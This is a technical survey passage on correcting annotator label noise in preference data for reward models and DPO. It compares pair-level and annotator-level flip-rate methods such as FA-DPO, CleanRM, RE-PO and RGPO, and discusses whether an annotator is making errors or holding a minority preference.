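Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of easy pairs and 18% of hard pairs, and the dataset has equal numbers of both. The average flip rate is then 10%. The last column shows the result of using that average to correct every recorded share.

| Pair | Clean share | Recorded share | Corrected with 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.93 | No finite gap |
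| Hard | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

An easy pair with a clean share of 0.80 and a hard pair with a clean share of 0.95 have the same recorded share, so no single flip rate can correct both. Correcting with the average flip rate makes the reward model overconfident on easy pairs and leaves it underconfident on hard ones. If pairs are hard because one response contains a subtle error, the reward model will penalize such errors too little.

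Annotators may err more than half the time on some pairs, for instance when a confidently stated falsehood fools most of them. A correction that assumes a 10% flip rate for every pair then strengthens the majority's wrong preference.

### Errors that follow the content

Experiments with simulated robots show how much the pattern of errors can matter. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to control a robot from comparisons between short clips of its movements. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used a scripted annotator that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. They then reversed between 10% and 40% of its labels, choosing which ones either uniformly at random or by one of eight rules based on the clips or the reward model's predictions. The agent learned with RIME, a method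 designed for uniform noise, which keeps labels that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses suspicious ones.

The table gives the final reward of a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, averaged over five runs.

| Which labels they reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Clips with very different joint torques | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
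| Clips with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Clips with nearly equal predicted rewards | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips with nearly equal predicted rewards | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Across this robot and two others, the eight rules led to a lower final reward than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. Standard deviations between runs were often above 100, so most single comparisons are weak evidence, but the collapse of HalfCheetah at 40% is too large to be chance. There were also clear exceptions. When a robot arm had to press a button and 40% of labels were wrong, reversing labels for clips with very different movements gave a final reward of 2,907, compared with 1,238 for uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognize such errors because the affected clips have an obvious feature in common.

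The rule based on predicted rewards introduces more label errors than a real annotator would. It flips every label where the predicted gap is below a threshold and none elsewhere, so the reward model learns the wrong preference for close pairs. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time.

The average flip rate is a poor guide to how much damage labeling errors do. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. It mislabeled 46% of pairs, yet the agent trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so they did little harm. Two larger versions of the model made far fewer mistakes, but their agents did somewhat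 worse than agents trained with uniform noise at the same rates. Those runs used a single random seed.

Li and colleagues also stress that RIME often did worse than methods with no defense against noise. It failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah comparisons, 63% of those with a walking robot and 56% of those with a four-legged one. But each comparison involved four methods, and a method with no advantage would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts against RIME.

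### Predicting the flip rate from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip rate in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). The loss has the same form as forward correction, except that the flip rate depends on the pair x:

−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)], where ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀).

Here p is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded choice, h(x) is a list of features, and w and w₀ are learned weights. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, perplexities (how improbable the text is under the policy) and implicit rewards from the policy. The reasoning is that long or unusual text is tiring to judge, and that annotators make more mistakes when two responses have similar rewards.

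Training begins with a period of ordinary DPO. It then alternates between updating the flip model with the policy held fixed and updating the policy with the flip model held fixed. In the policy updates, each label has the same pull toward the recorded choice as under the forward-corrected loss, but with the pair's own flip rate ε(x) in place of ε:

| Estimated flip rate | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
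|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect. Above 0.5, the policy learns to prefer the response that the annotator rejected. Methods with a constant flip rate below 0.5 cannot reverse a label in this way, because they assume that the majority is right for every pair.

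FA-DPO still cannot represent a simple bias toward longer responses. Its features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the flip rate cannot depend on which response is better. As with the annotator who favored one model's responses, correcting with an average of the two error rates can strengthen the bias instead of removing it. To capture the bias, FA-DPO would need two error rates per pair, one for when the longer response is better and one for when the shorter response is better.

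To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a random logistic model of the flip rate and reversed the label of every pair whose rate exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the model to control the share of pairs that were flipped. FA-DPO had to predict the flips from the length features alone. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, correctly ranked clean test pairs from HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF in which the better response is usually easy to identify.

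| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

DPO's accuracy falls by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of flipped labels, as expected if the model had learned reversed preferences for the affected kinds of pairs. Every such pair has a reversed label, so no correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, and a constant correction like rDPO's helps little.

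The same feature of the test makes the task easier for FA-DPO. Once the flip model has identified the affected pairs, a label that is certainly reversed is as informative as a correct one. This would explain why accuracy barely falls on HH_Golden and even rises on UltraFeedback, from 67.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 70.8% with 40%. Real annotators would miss a subtle error on some pairs and catch it on similar ones, so no flip model could identify the wrong labels from length. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can find a group of systematically reversed labels, which is a different task from correcting scattered mistakes.

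### When the model can blame the annotators

Using the reward gap to predict the flip rate lets the model treat its own errors as annotator errors. The transition equation, rearranged, is

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(σ(Δ) − 0.5),

so the labels determine only the product on the right. A model that exaggerates the second factor can compensate by raising ε. With a constant flip rate this works at one size of gap but fails at others. It works almost everywhere if ε can depend on the gap.

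Suppose nobody ever slips, and the model's gaps are all twice as large as the clean ones.

| Clean gap | Recorded share | Model's gap | Model's σ(Δ) | Flip rate that hides the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The required flip rate falls steadily as the gap grows, as we would expect if annotators struggle with close pairs. FA-DPO's logistic form can reproduce this pattern well. With ε = σ(−0.8 − 0.35m), where m is the size of the model's gap, the predicted shares are within about one percentage point of the recorded ones in all four rows. The labels would therefore barely penalize the model for doubling its gaps, and the flip model would imply that annotators mislabel a fifth or more of close pairs.

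Neither of Xu and colleagues' two proofs rules this out. One shows that the loss recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are right. The other shows that the flip model converges to the right weights if the policy already gives the right clean probabilities and no pair is an exact toss-up. Training has to learn the flip rates and the clean probabilities together, so neither is right at the start.

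The experiments don't settle the matter either. FA-DPO used only length when flips were injected. It used all its features when none were injected, but then nobody knew which labels were wrong. A developer could keep memorized labels from distorting the gap by computing it with a separate model that has not trained on the pair, but that wouldn't reveal the right scale. Relabeling a sample would, because it would show whether annotators mislabel a fifth of close pairs.

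As with a constant flip rate, we cannot tell from the labels alone whether the rewards are reversed and the flip rates are above one half. FA-DPO doesn't keep ε below one half, so it depends on its initial period of ordinary DPO to avoid reversed rewards. This may be why accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped was 77% to 85% without that period and 97% to 99% with it.

### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

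SelectiveRM (Pan et al., ICML 2026) discards the labels that fit worst with those of similar responses instead of estimating a flip rate for each example. The method applies to ratings of single responses, which Pan and colleagues reduced to two classes, high and low.

SelectiveRM relies on optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. One set consists of responses with their recorded labels and the other of the same responses with the model's predictions. Matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j costs

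‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a response's embedding (its internal representation in a pretrained reward model), r is the recorded label, r̂ is the prediction and ℓ is the loss. A cheap match therefore needs two similar responses and a prediction that agrees with the label. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything. Partial optimal transport matches only a share κ and leaves out whatever would cost most. The reward model then trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats.

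Ten nearly identical responses might each have a predicted probability of 0.9 of being high, with nine labeled high and one labeled low. The penalty for matching a label is 0.11 for each high label and 2.30 for the low one, unless the solver can match the low label to a low prediction for a response not too far away. With κ = 0.9, the solver can leave the low label unmatched, in which case it has no influence on training.

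But the low label may not be a mistake. If one careful annotator in ten would rate such a response as low, 0.9 is already the right prediction, and dropping the label pushes the prediction toward 1. The filter also depends on mistakes being isolated. If annotators generally overrate long, confident responses, neighboring labels will agree and SelectiveRM will keep them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern.

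Choosing κ again requires estimating a single error rate for the dataset. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of that rate, so the implausibly high estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP would lead SelectiveRM to discard a large share of both datasets. They prove a bound on the reward model's error for the matched examples, but the proof requires a loss that is bounded, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. They train with cross-entropy, which has none of these properties.

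Both parts of the method helped in their tests. On HelpSteer, a model without correction had an R² of 0.087. R² measures the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average label, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Full transport with embeddings raised R² to 0.259, partial transport without embeddings to 0.279, and partial transport with embeddings to 0.308.

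### Two error rates for every response

CleanRM, which the same group published in October 2026, uses trusted labels to estimate how error rates vary. Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. A small network reads a response's embedding and outputs two error rates, μ(x) for clean positives and ν(x) for clean negatives. These rates turn each recorded label r, which is 1 or 0, into a recovered label:

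(r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)).

With the film-review rates of μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a recorded positive becomes 1.29 and a recorded negative becomes −0.14. Averaged over the labels annotators would give, these values come to 1 for a clean positive and 0 for a clean negative.

Training adjusts the error rates until the recovered labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses, as measured by the full optimal transport cost. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with backward correction, using each response's own error rates, μ(x) and ν(x). If those rates are right, the corrected loss is unbiased for the same reason as with constant rates.

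It is less certain that the procedure finds the right rates. The proof that it does averages many recorded labels for the same response, separately for each clean class, but the algorithm has only one label per response. Even at the true rates, individual recovered labels do not look like clean labels. For example, in a group of similar reviews of which 80% are clean positives, matching recovered labels to clean ones gives a squared loss of 0.24 at the true rates, but only 0.14 if the network sets both rates to zero. The procedure could therefore favor rates that are too low, although CleanRM also rescales the losses within each batch, which may offset this. Comparing the estimated rates with the simulated ones would test this directly, but Pan and colleagues evaluate the method by the accuracy of the final reward model.

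Backward correction amplifies labels more as their error rates rise. When each pair has its own rate, it therefore gives the most weight to the least reliable labels, whereas FA-DPO gives them almost none. CleanRM nonetheless did better on HelpSteer with backward correction (R² of 0.343) than with forward correction (0.232). Patrini and colleagues found the opposite on images. The difference may arise because CleanRM trains only a small network on top of an existing reward model, and a small network is less able to keep lowering a loss that has no lower limit.

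### Classification methods on reward data

The two papers by Pan and colleagues include the most direct test of whether methods from classification work on reward data. For SelectiveRM, they flipped labels at a nominal rate of 20% in each class. For CleanRM, they trained a reward model on clean labels and used its predictions to set a different flip probability for each response. The table gives R² on clean test labels. NDX is a recent loss correction for noise that depends on the example, and TrainRef uses a small clean set to curate the noisy data.

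| Method | HelpSteer, 20% flips | HelpSteer, varying flips | UltraFeedback, varying flips | PKU-SafeRLHF, varying flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| HOC | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.410 | 0.689 |
| GLC | – | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| NDX | – | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
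| TrainRef | – | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one global rate | – | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | – | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Forward correction and HOC, classical methods that estimate one matrix for the whole dataset, beat no correction in every column. When flip rates varied, methods that allowed for this did much better. Replacing CleanRM's individual rates with a single global one cut its R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. That comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of individual rates, because the global version also forces μ and ν to be equal.

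Letting the rates vary mattered more than having clean labels. GLC, which uses clean labels to estimate a single matrix of flip rates for all pairs, did worse than NDX, which lets the rates vary but uses no clean labels. CleanRM also needed fewer clean labels than it had. On UltraFeedback with average error rates of 20%, its R² stayed above 0.47 when the clean set was cut from 5% of the training data to about 1%.

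The large gains on HelpSteer partly reflect its unbalanced classes. The published errors and R² values imply that the two classes are split about 90 to 10. If annotators reverse 20% of labels in each class, the smaller class grows from 10% to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 26% of the labels. A model that learned only this share would have an R² of −0.28. Pan and colleagues attribute the negative score without correction to memorized noise, but a wrong average would be enough to produce it. Flips don't shift the average for comparisons in random order, because each position wins half the time.

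PKU-SafeRLHF is a better guide to comparisons because its classes are almost equal in size. The methods rank in much the same order there, but forward correction improves on the uncorrected score by only 0.03, and CleanRM improves on it by 0.15.

All of these results come from ratings of single responses, and the "clean" labels are the datasets' original ratings split at a threshold, so they keep any mistakes in those ratings. The models are small networks on top of a pretrained reward model, which had learned a good deal about response quality before any training on the noisy labels. The varying noise was also relatively easy to learn, since it came from a reward model's predictions and the methods used similar features. Human errors may depend on things that an embedding barely captures, such as whether the annotator checked a fact.

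Pan and colleagues list extending CleanRM to comparisons as future work. The loss would be simple to adapt. With one flip rate per pair, it becomes rDPO with ε(x) in place of ε. Estimating the rates would be harder, because a bias toward long or polished responses requires two rates per pair, and the clean set would need enough pairs in which the longer or more polished response is worse.

FA-DPO was tested on actual comparisons, where it helped a larger model as well as small ones. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B trained with FA-DPO ranked 78.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 66.6% for the best alternative, and its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1%. The flips again followed the threshold rule, which suits FA-DPO.

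The only result without simulated noise comes from Pythia-1B on the original UltraFeedback labels. FA-DPO ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 70.8% for ROPO and 68.2% for DPO. With about 1,400 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the lead over ROPO is uncertain. FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9%, nearly the same as DPO's 67.0%.

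## Error rates of individual annotators

Flip rates can also differ from one annotator to the next. A rate of 10% for a whole dataset could mean that everyone errs on a tenth of pairs, or that four fifths of annotators never err and the rest choose at random. In the second case, a developer could get a clean dataset by dropping the labels of the annotators who choose at random. Identifying them requires a record of who gave each label and a way to score annotators without knowing the right answers.

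### Several labels for the same pair

The Dawid-Skene model (1979) scores annotators by how they agree with one another. It assumes that every pair of responses has one true preference, that each annotator has their own noise transition matrix, and that annotators err independently. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applies the model to preference labels, with a third label for ties.

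The true preferences and the error rates are both unknown at first, but either would be easy to work out from the other, so expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between them. The expectation step uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible true preference for each pair. The maximization step uses those probabilities as fractional counts to update each annotator's error rates and the overall share of each true preference. The recorded labels never become less probable from one round to the next, but EM can converge to a solution that isn't the best one.

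Suppose three annotators currently have error rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. The first prefers response A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that A is better is

(0.95 × 0.15 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 0.53.

The first annotator's vote slightly outweighs the other two combined. The maximization step then adds 0.47 to the first annotator's expected error count and 0.53 to each of the others'.

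With two possible labels and one error rate per annotator, the rates follow directly from how often annotators agree. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

c₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

A third annotator provides c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything about annotators 2 and 3:

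(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃.

| Annotators | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| 1 and 3 | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 67.5% | 0.35 |

Here (1 − 2e₁)² is 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.9 and e₁ is 5%. The same calculation gives 15% for the second annotator and 25% for the third. If all three label the same 1,000 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish the first annotator's error rate from the second's with any confidence.

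Like the single error rate estimated from agreement, these rates include close calls as well as slips. They are too low if annotators make the same mistakes, as Okabe and colleagues' experts may have done.

Huang and colleagues use the results in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), which trains a policy on the inferred preferences. It drops pairs whose most likely true label is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weights range from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. They tested RGPO on real labels from MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, RGPO raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, the rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

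It isn't clear that telling annotators apart produced the improvement. A simple vote classed 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while the Dawid-Skene model classed 29% as ties, so RGPO also discarded many more contested pairs. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. Comparing RGPO with a version that uses one noise matrix for all annotators would have tested the effect more directly.

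The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as a separate annotator. This gave six "annotators" for 11,824 pairs. They present these as stand-ins and point out that the six positions have different scoring patterns. But if some positions are filled only when earlier annotators disagree, those positions will look unreliable regardless of who fills them.

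### One label per pair

Most preference pairs have only one label, so an annotator's reliability can be estimated only by comparing their labels with the shared reward model's predictions. Suppose the model gives its preferred response an average probability of 0.8 on one annotator's pairs. An annotator who never flips a label would agree with the model 80% of the time, and one with a flip rate of ε would agree 0.8 − 0.6ε of the time. Agreement of 68% therefore implies a flip rate of 20%. The standard error of this estimate is about 11 percentage points with 50 labels and 2.5 points with 1,000.

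This estimate also includes the reward model's mistakes. If the model is poor at judging medical answers, the doctor who labels them will seem to make more errors than they do. As with a shared flip rate, the estimate should use labels the model hasn't trained on.

There are two standard ways to give each annotator j a reliability. One is a flip rate ε_j and the other is a signed scale k_j:

P(first preferred) = (1 − ε_j)σ(Δ) + ε_jσ(−Δ),
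P(first preferred) = σ(k_jΔ).

CrowdBT, a 2013 model for ranking items from crowd workers' comparisons, uses the flip rate. The flip rate describes an annotator who judges responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts but sometimes records the opposite choice, however large the gap in quality. The signed scale, k_j, describes how sensitive an annotator is to differences in quality. An annotator with k_j = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with k_j = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative k_j tends to choose the worse response. The scale is like the attention term in Xing's model, but varies by annotator instead of by pair.

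The two forms differ in the same way as label flips and a higher temperature. A flip rate keeps accuracy below a ceiling even at large gaps, while a positive scale lets accuracy keep rising as the gap grows. Pairs with an obvious winner are therefore the most useful for deciding which form fits.

As with temperature, comparisons cannot separate the signed scales from the size of the rewards, so each method fixes one of them by convention, and that choice affects what σ(Δ) means. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) sets the largest scale to 1 in absolute value, so σ(Δ) predicts the choices of the most consistent annotator. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets the typical size of the rewards to 1, so a developer has to multiply Δ by an annotator's scale before applying σ to predict that annotator's choices.

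Shejole and colleagues fit the signed scale with an EM procedure that needs no trusted labels, whereas CrowdBT needs them to set its starting values. They tested both methods on two real crowdsourced datasets with known correct answers. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

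| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all workers equal | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| CrowdBT (flip rates) | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Shejole and colleagues (signed scales) | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Neither form is clearly better, and on the face dataset both barely improve on treating all workers alike. That dataset already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, both methods degraded much less than the plain Bradley-Terry model. In their simulations, accuracy also fell as they spread a fixed number of comparisons over more workers.

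Annotators' error rates are harder to estimate from preference data, because a typical response appears in only one comparison. The average face appeared in about 55 comparisons, so its score was well established no matter which worker was being evaluated.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the rewards in the signed-scale model are identifiable except for their overall level, scale and sign if comparisons link all the items and annotators are linked by labeling some of the same pairs. Without shared pairs, there may be another ambiguity. If one annotator labels only code and another labels only poems, and the second annotator's votes are close to even, either that annotator is inconsistent or the poems are of similar quality. A shared reward model will favor one explanation, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. Having both annotators label some of the same poems would help show which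 explanation is right.

### Reversing every reward and every annotator

The formula for three annotators gives the square of 1 − 2e₁, so a value of 0.81 fits an error rate of 95% as well as one of 5%. Rates of 95%, 85% and 75% would produce the same agreement as 5%, 15% and 25%. Reward models have the same problem, whether annotators share one flip rate or each have their own. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace each ε_j with 1 − ε_j, or each k_j with −k_j, the probability of every label stays the same. More labels from the same annotators would not reveal the reversal, however many we collected, and a policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn to write the worst responses.

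A developer needs only a few trusted labels to tell the correct reward model from its reverse. If the correct model ranks 70% of pairs correctly, its reverse ranks 30% correctly. On 50 trusted labels, the correct model would then score higher more than 99% of the time. Without trusted labels, a developer has to assume that reliable annotators outnumber those who systematically choose the worse response.

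Training has to start in a way that lets the majority of annotators determine the direction of the rewards. Hosseini and colleagues start all rewards at zero and trust all annotators equally, so the first update moves the rewards toward whatever most annotators prefer. Later updates reduce the trust placed in annotators who disagree with those rewards, and their scales may become negative. The table shows how often this method recovered the correct direction with four simulated experts, in 200 runs of each mixture. The last column shows the results when the rewards started at large random values.

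| Experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They also trained simulated robots, using four or five simulated experts who each labeled different pairs. In one task, the robot had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts always labeled according to reversed rewards. The agent trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all labels as equally reliable, almost never succeeded, and RIME succeeded roughly half as often as the new method. The new method's lead was smaller when the fourth expert chose at random.

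Hosseini and colleagues replaced the signed scales with flip rates for a walking robot. The score then leveled off at about 850 instead of 950, and dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training. This is weak evidence for signed scales, because the full method also reduces the weight of experts with scales near zero. Without that weighting, the signed-scale version scored about 550. Both forms can represent reliable, random and reversed experts exactly, so much of the difference probably comes from how the methods train.

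### Learning reliability while training a policy

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the flip-rate form to language models. Their method adds an EM procedure to DPO and similar losses. For each label, it first computes the probability that the annotator recorded the clean preference:

w = (1 − ε_j)p / [(1 − ε_j)p + ε_j(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice. The policy then trains as if a fraction w of the label supported that choice and the rest supported the other response. The annotator's flip rate moves toward the average of 1 − w over their labels.

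When the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of p = 0.2 and the annotator's flip rate is 10%, the probability w that the label is correct is 0.69. At a flip rate of 40%, w is 0.27. The pull toward the recorded choice, w − p, is 0.49 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The forward-corrected loss gives the same pulls at those flip rates. RE-PO is therefore forward correction with a separate flip rate for each annotator, learned during training.

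RE-PO and RGPO both report results for DPO on MultiPref's real labels, with a separate reliability estimate for each of the dataset's 227 annotators. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer.

| Method | Model | DPO | With annotator reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |
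| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 52.0 |

RE-PO's gains were similar when Cao and colleagues used a different model as the judge. But on MultiPref they did not test a flip rate shared by all annotators, so the results don't show how much the individual rates contributed to the gains.

RE-PO's largest gain in the paper was on UltraFeedback, where it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. That data has no annotator identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated it as the work of one annotator, which means the gain did not come from modeling differences between annotators. The gain also depended on the initial flip rate. The win rate was 35.5% with an initial flip rate of 10%, but about 31% with 1%, 25% or 45%.

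Cao and colleagues checked the estimated flip rates only against simulated noise. They made copies of UltraFeedback for one or two artificial annotators, flipped some of the labels, and found that the estimates followed the true rates closely. They also proved that the estimates converge to the true rates, but the proof assumes that the policy already gives the correct clean probabilities, which in real training it has to learn from the same labels.

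RE-PO estimated flip rates near zero for most annotators on MultiPref. Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of only 0.65 for the same 227 annotators, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among the three labels. The results are compatible because the two methods define errors differently. The Dawid-Skene model counts close calls as errors, while RE-PO attributes them to a small reward gap. RE-PO also scores annotators on labels that the policy is training on, so memorization could push its flip rates toward zero.

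### Annotators with few labels

Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labeled very few pairs. Small samples produce extreme estimates, so a developer who removes the lowest scorers may remove people who were unlucky. A standard remedy is to shrink each annotator's estimate toward the average, and more so for those who have given fewer labels.

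Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for people who score responses from 0 to 100. Each person's score is modeled as a slope times the reward model's output, plus an offset. The slope reflects how strongly the person reacts to differences in quality, and the offset reflects how generous they are. The final estimate is

ω × (the person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

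where τ² is the variance of the true values between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate.

The same formula could apply to flip rates. If flip rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across annotators, an annotator with 50 labels and an estimated flip rate of 30% has ω = 25 / (25 + 121) = 0.17, which gives a shrunken estimate of 13%.

Raj tested the method on real scores from 1,394 people in PRISM. A shared fit, with one slope and offset for everyone, had a typical error of 25.52 points in predicting a held-out score. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the shared fit's error. Shrinkage mattered most for people with little data. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to beat the shared fit without shrinkage, but only five with it. At around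 three ratings, they were worse than the shared fit even with shrinkage.

Most of this improvement would disappear in comparisons, because an annotator's offset applies to both responses and cancels out. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Only the slope remains in a comparison, where it plays the same role as the signed scale k_j. On MultiPref, which records preferences instead of 0–100 scores, Raj found a gain of only 0.47%.

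The correction doesn't change which response the reward model ranks higher, because a positive slope keeps the order. The model ranked 68.34% of PRISM pairs correctly with and without it. The correction lowered the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7%, and most of that reduction came from a minority of users.

### Error or dissent

All these methods judge an annotator against a consensus label or a shared reward, both of which the group determines. An annotator with unusual but firm preferences can therefore get the same score as a careless one. For example, in a dataset where most people have clear preferences, a careless annotator might share those preferences but slip on 40% of pairs. Another annotator might prefer much shorter answers than most people do, disagree with the majority on 39% of pairs, and slip on fewer than 3%.

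| | Agrees with the majority | Makes the same choice again |
|---|---|---|
| Careless annotator | 60% | 52% |
| Annotator who prefers short answers | 60% | 95% |

A method that uses only the first column would give both annotators a flip rate of 40%. It would discount the second annotator's labels, although nearly all of them accurately reflect that person's preferences. Signed scales can make the outcome worse. Few people deliberately pick the response they like less, so an annotator with a negative scale probably has different preferences from the majority. The method would reverse that person's labels and treat them as evidence for the majority's preferences.

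This is a practical concern for RE-PO and RGPO. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. The effect in their appendix is smaller. Compared with using everyone, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 labels (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so 11.3% is the better figure for filtering.

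Some of those 17 changes could be due to chance, because the dataset concentrates on borderline prompts and the simulated majorities came from groups of five people. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if they kept only a random half of the annotators.

It is also uncertain whether the filter removed errors. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who considers each prompt on its merits may vary more than someone who rates everything about weapons as dangerous. The less consistent half rated harm 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias in unreliable ratings, but the filter could equally be removing a more permissive view.

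One reply to the objection, from Huang and colleagues, is that their inferred preference summarizes the group and isn't meant as the one correct answer. RGPO also drops many contested pairs instead of siding with the majority. This avoids training against the minority on those pairs, but it removes the evidence that people disagree.

Another reply is that filtering may not remove any particular social group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. Their analysis included only 97 annotators, so it could rule out large effects but not small ones. Minority views, such as a preference for short answers, also need not follow demographic lines.

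Shrinkage limits how far a few unusual labels can lower someone's score, but it also has a drawback for minorities. If people from underrepresented groups give fewer ratings, shrinkage moves their estimates closest to the average. Raj's method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to a decision.

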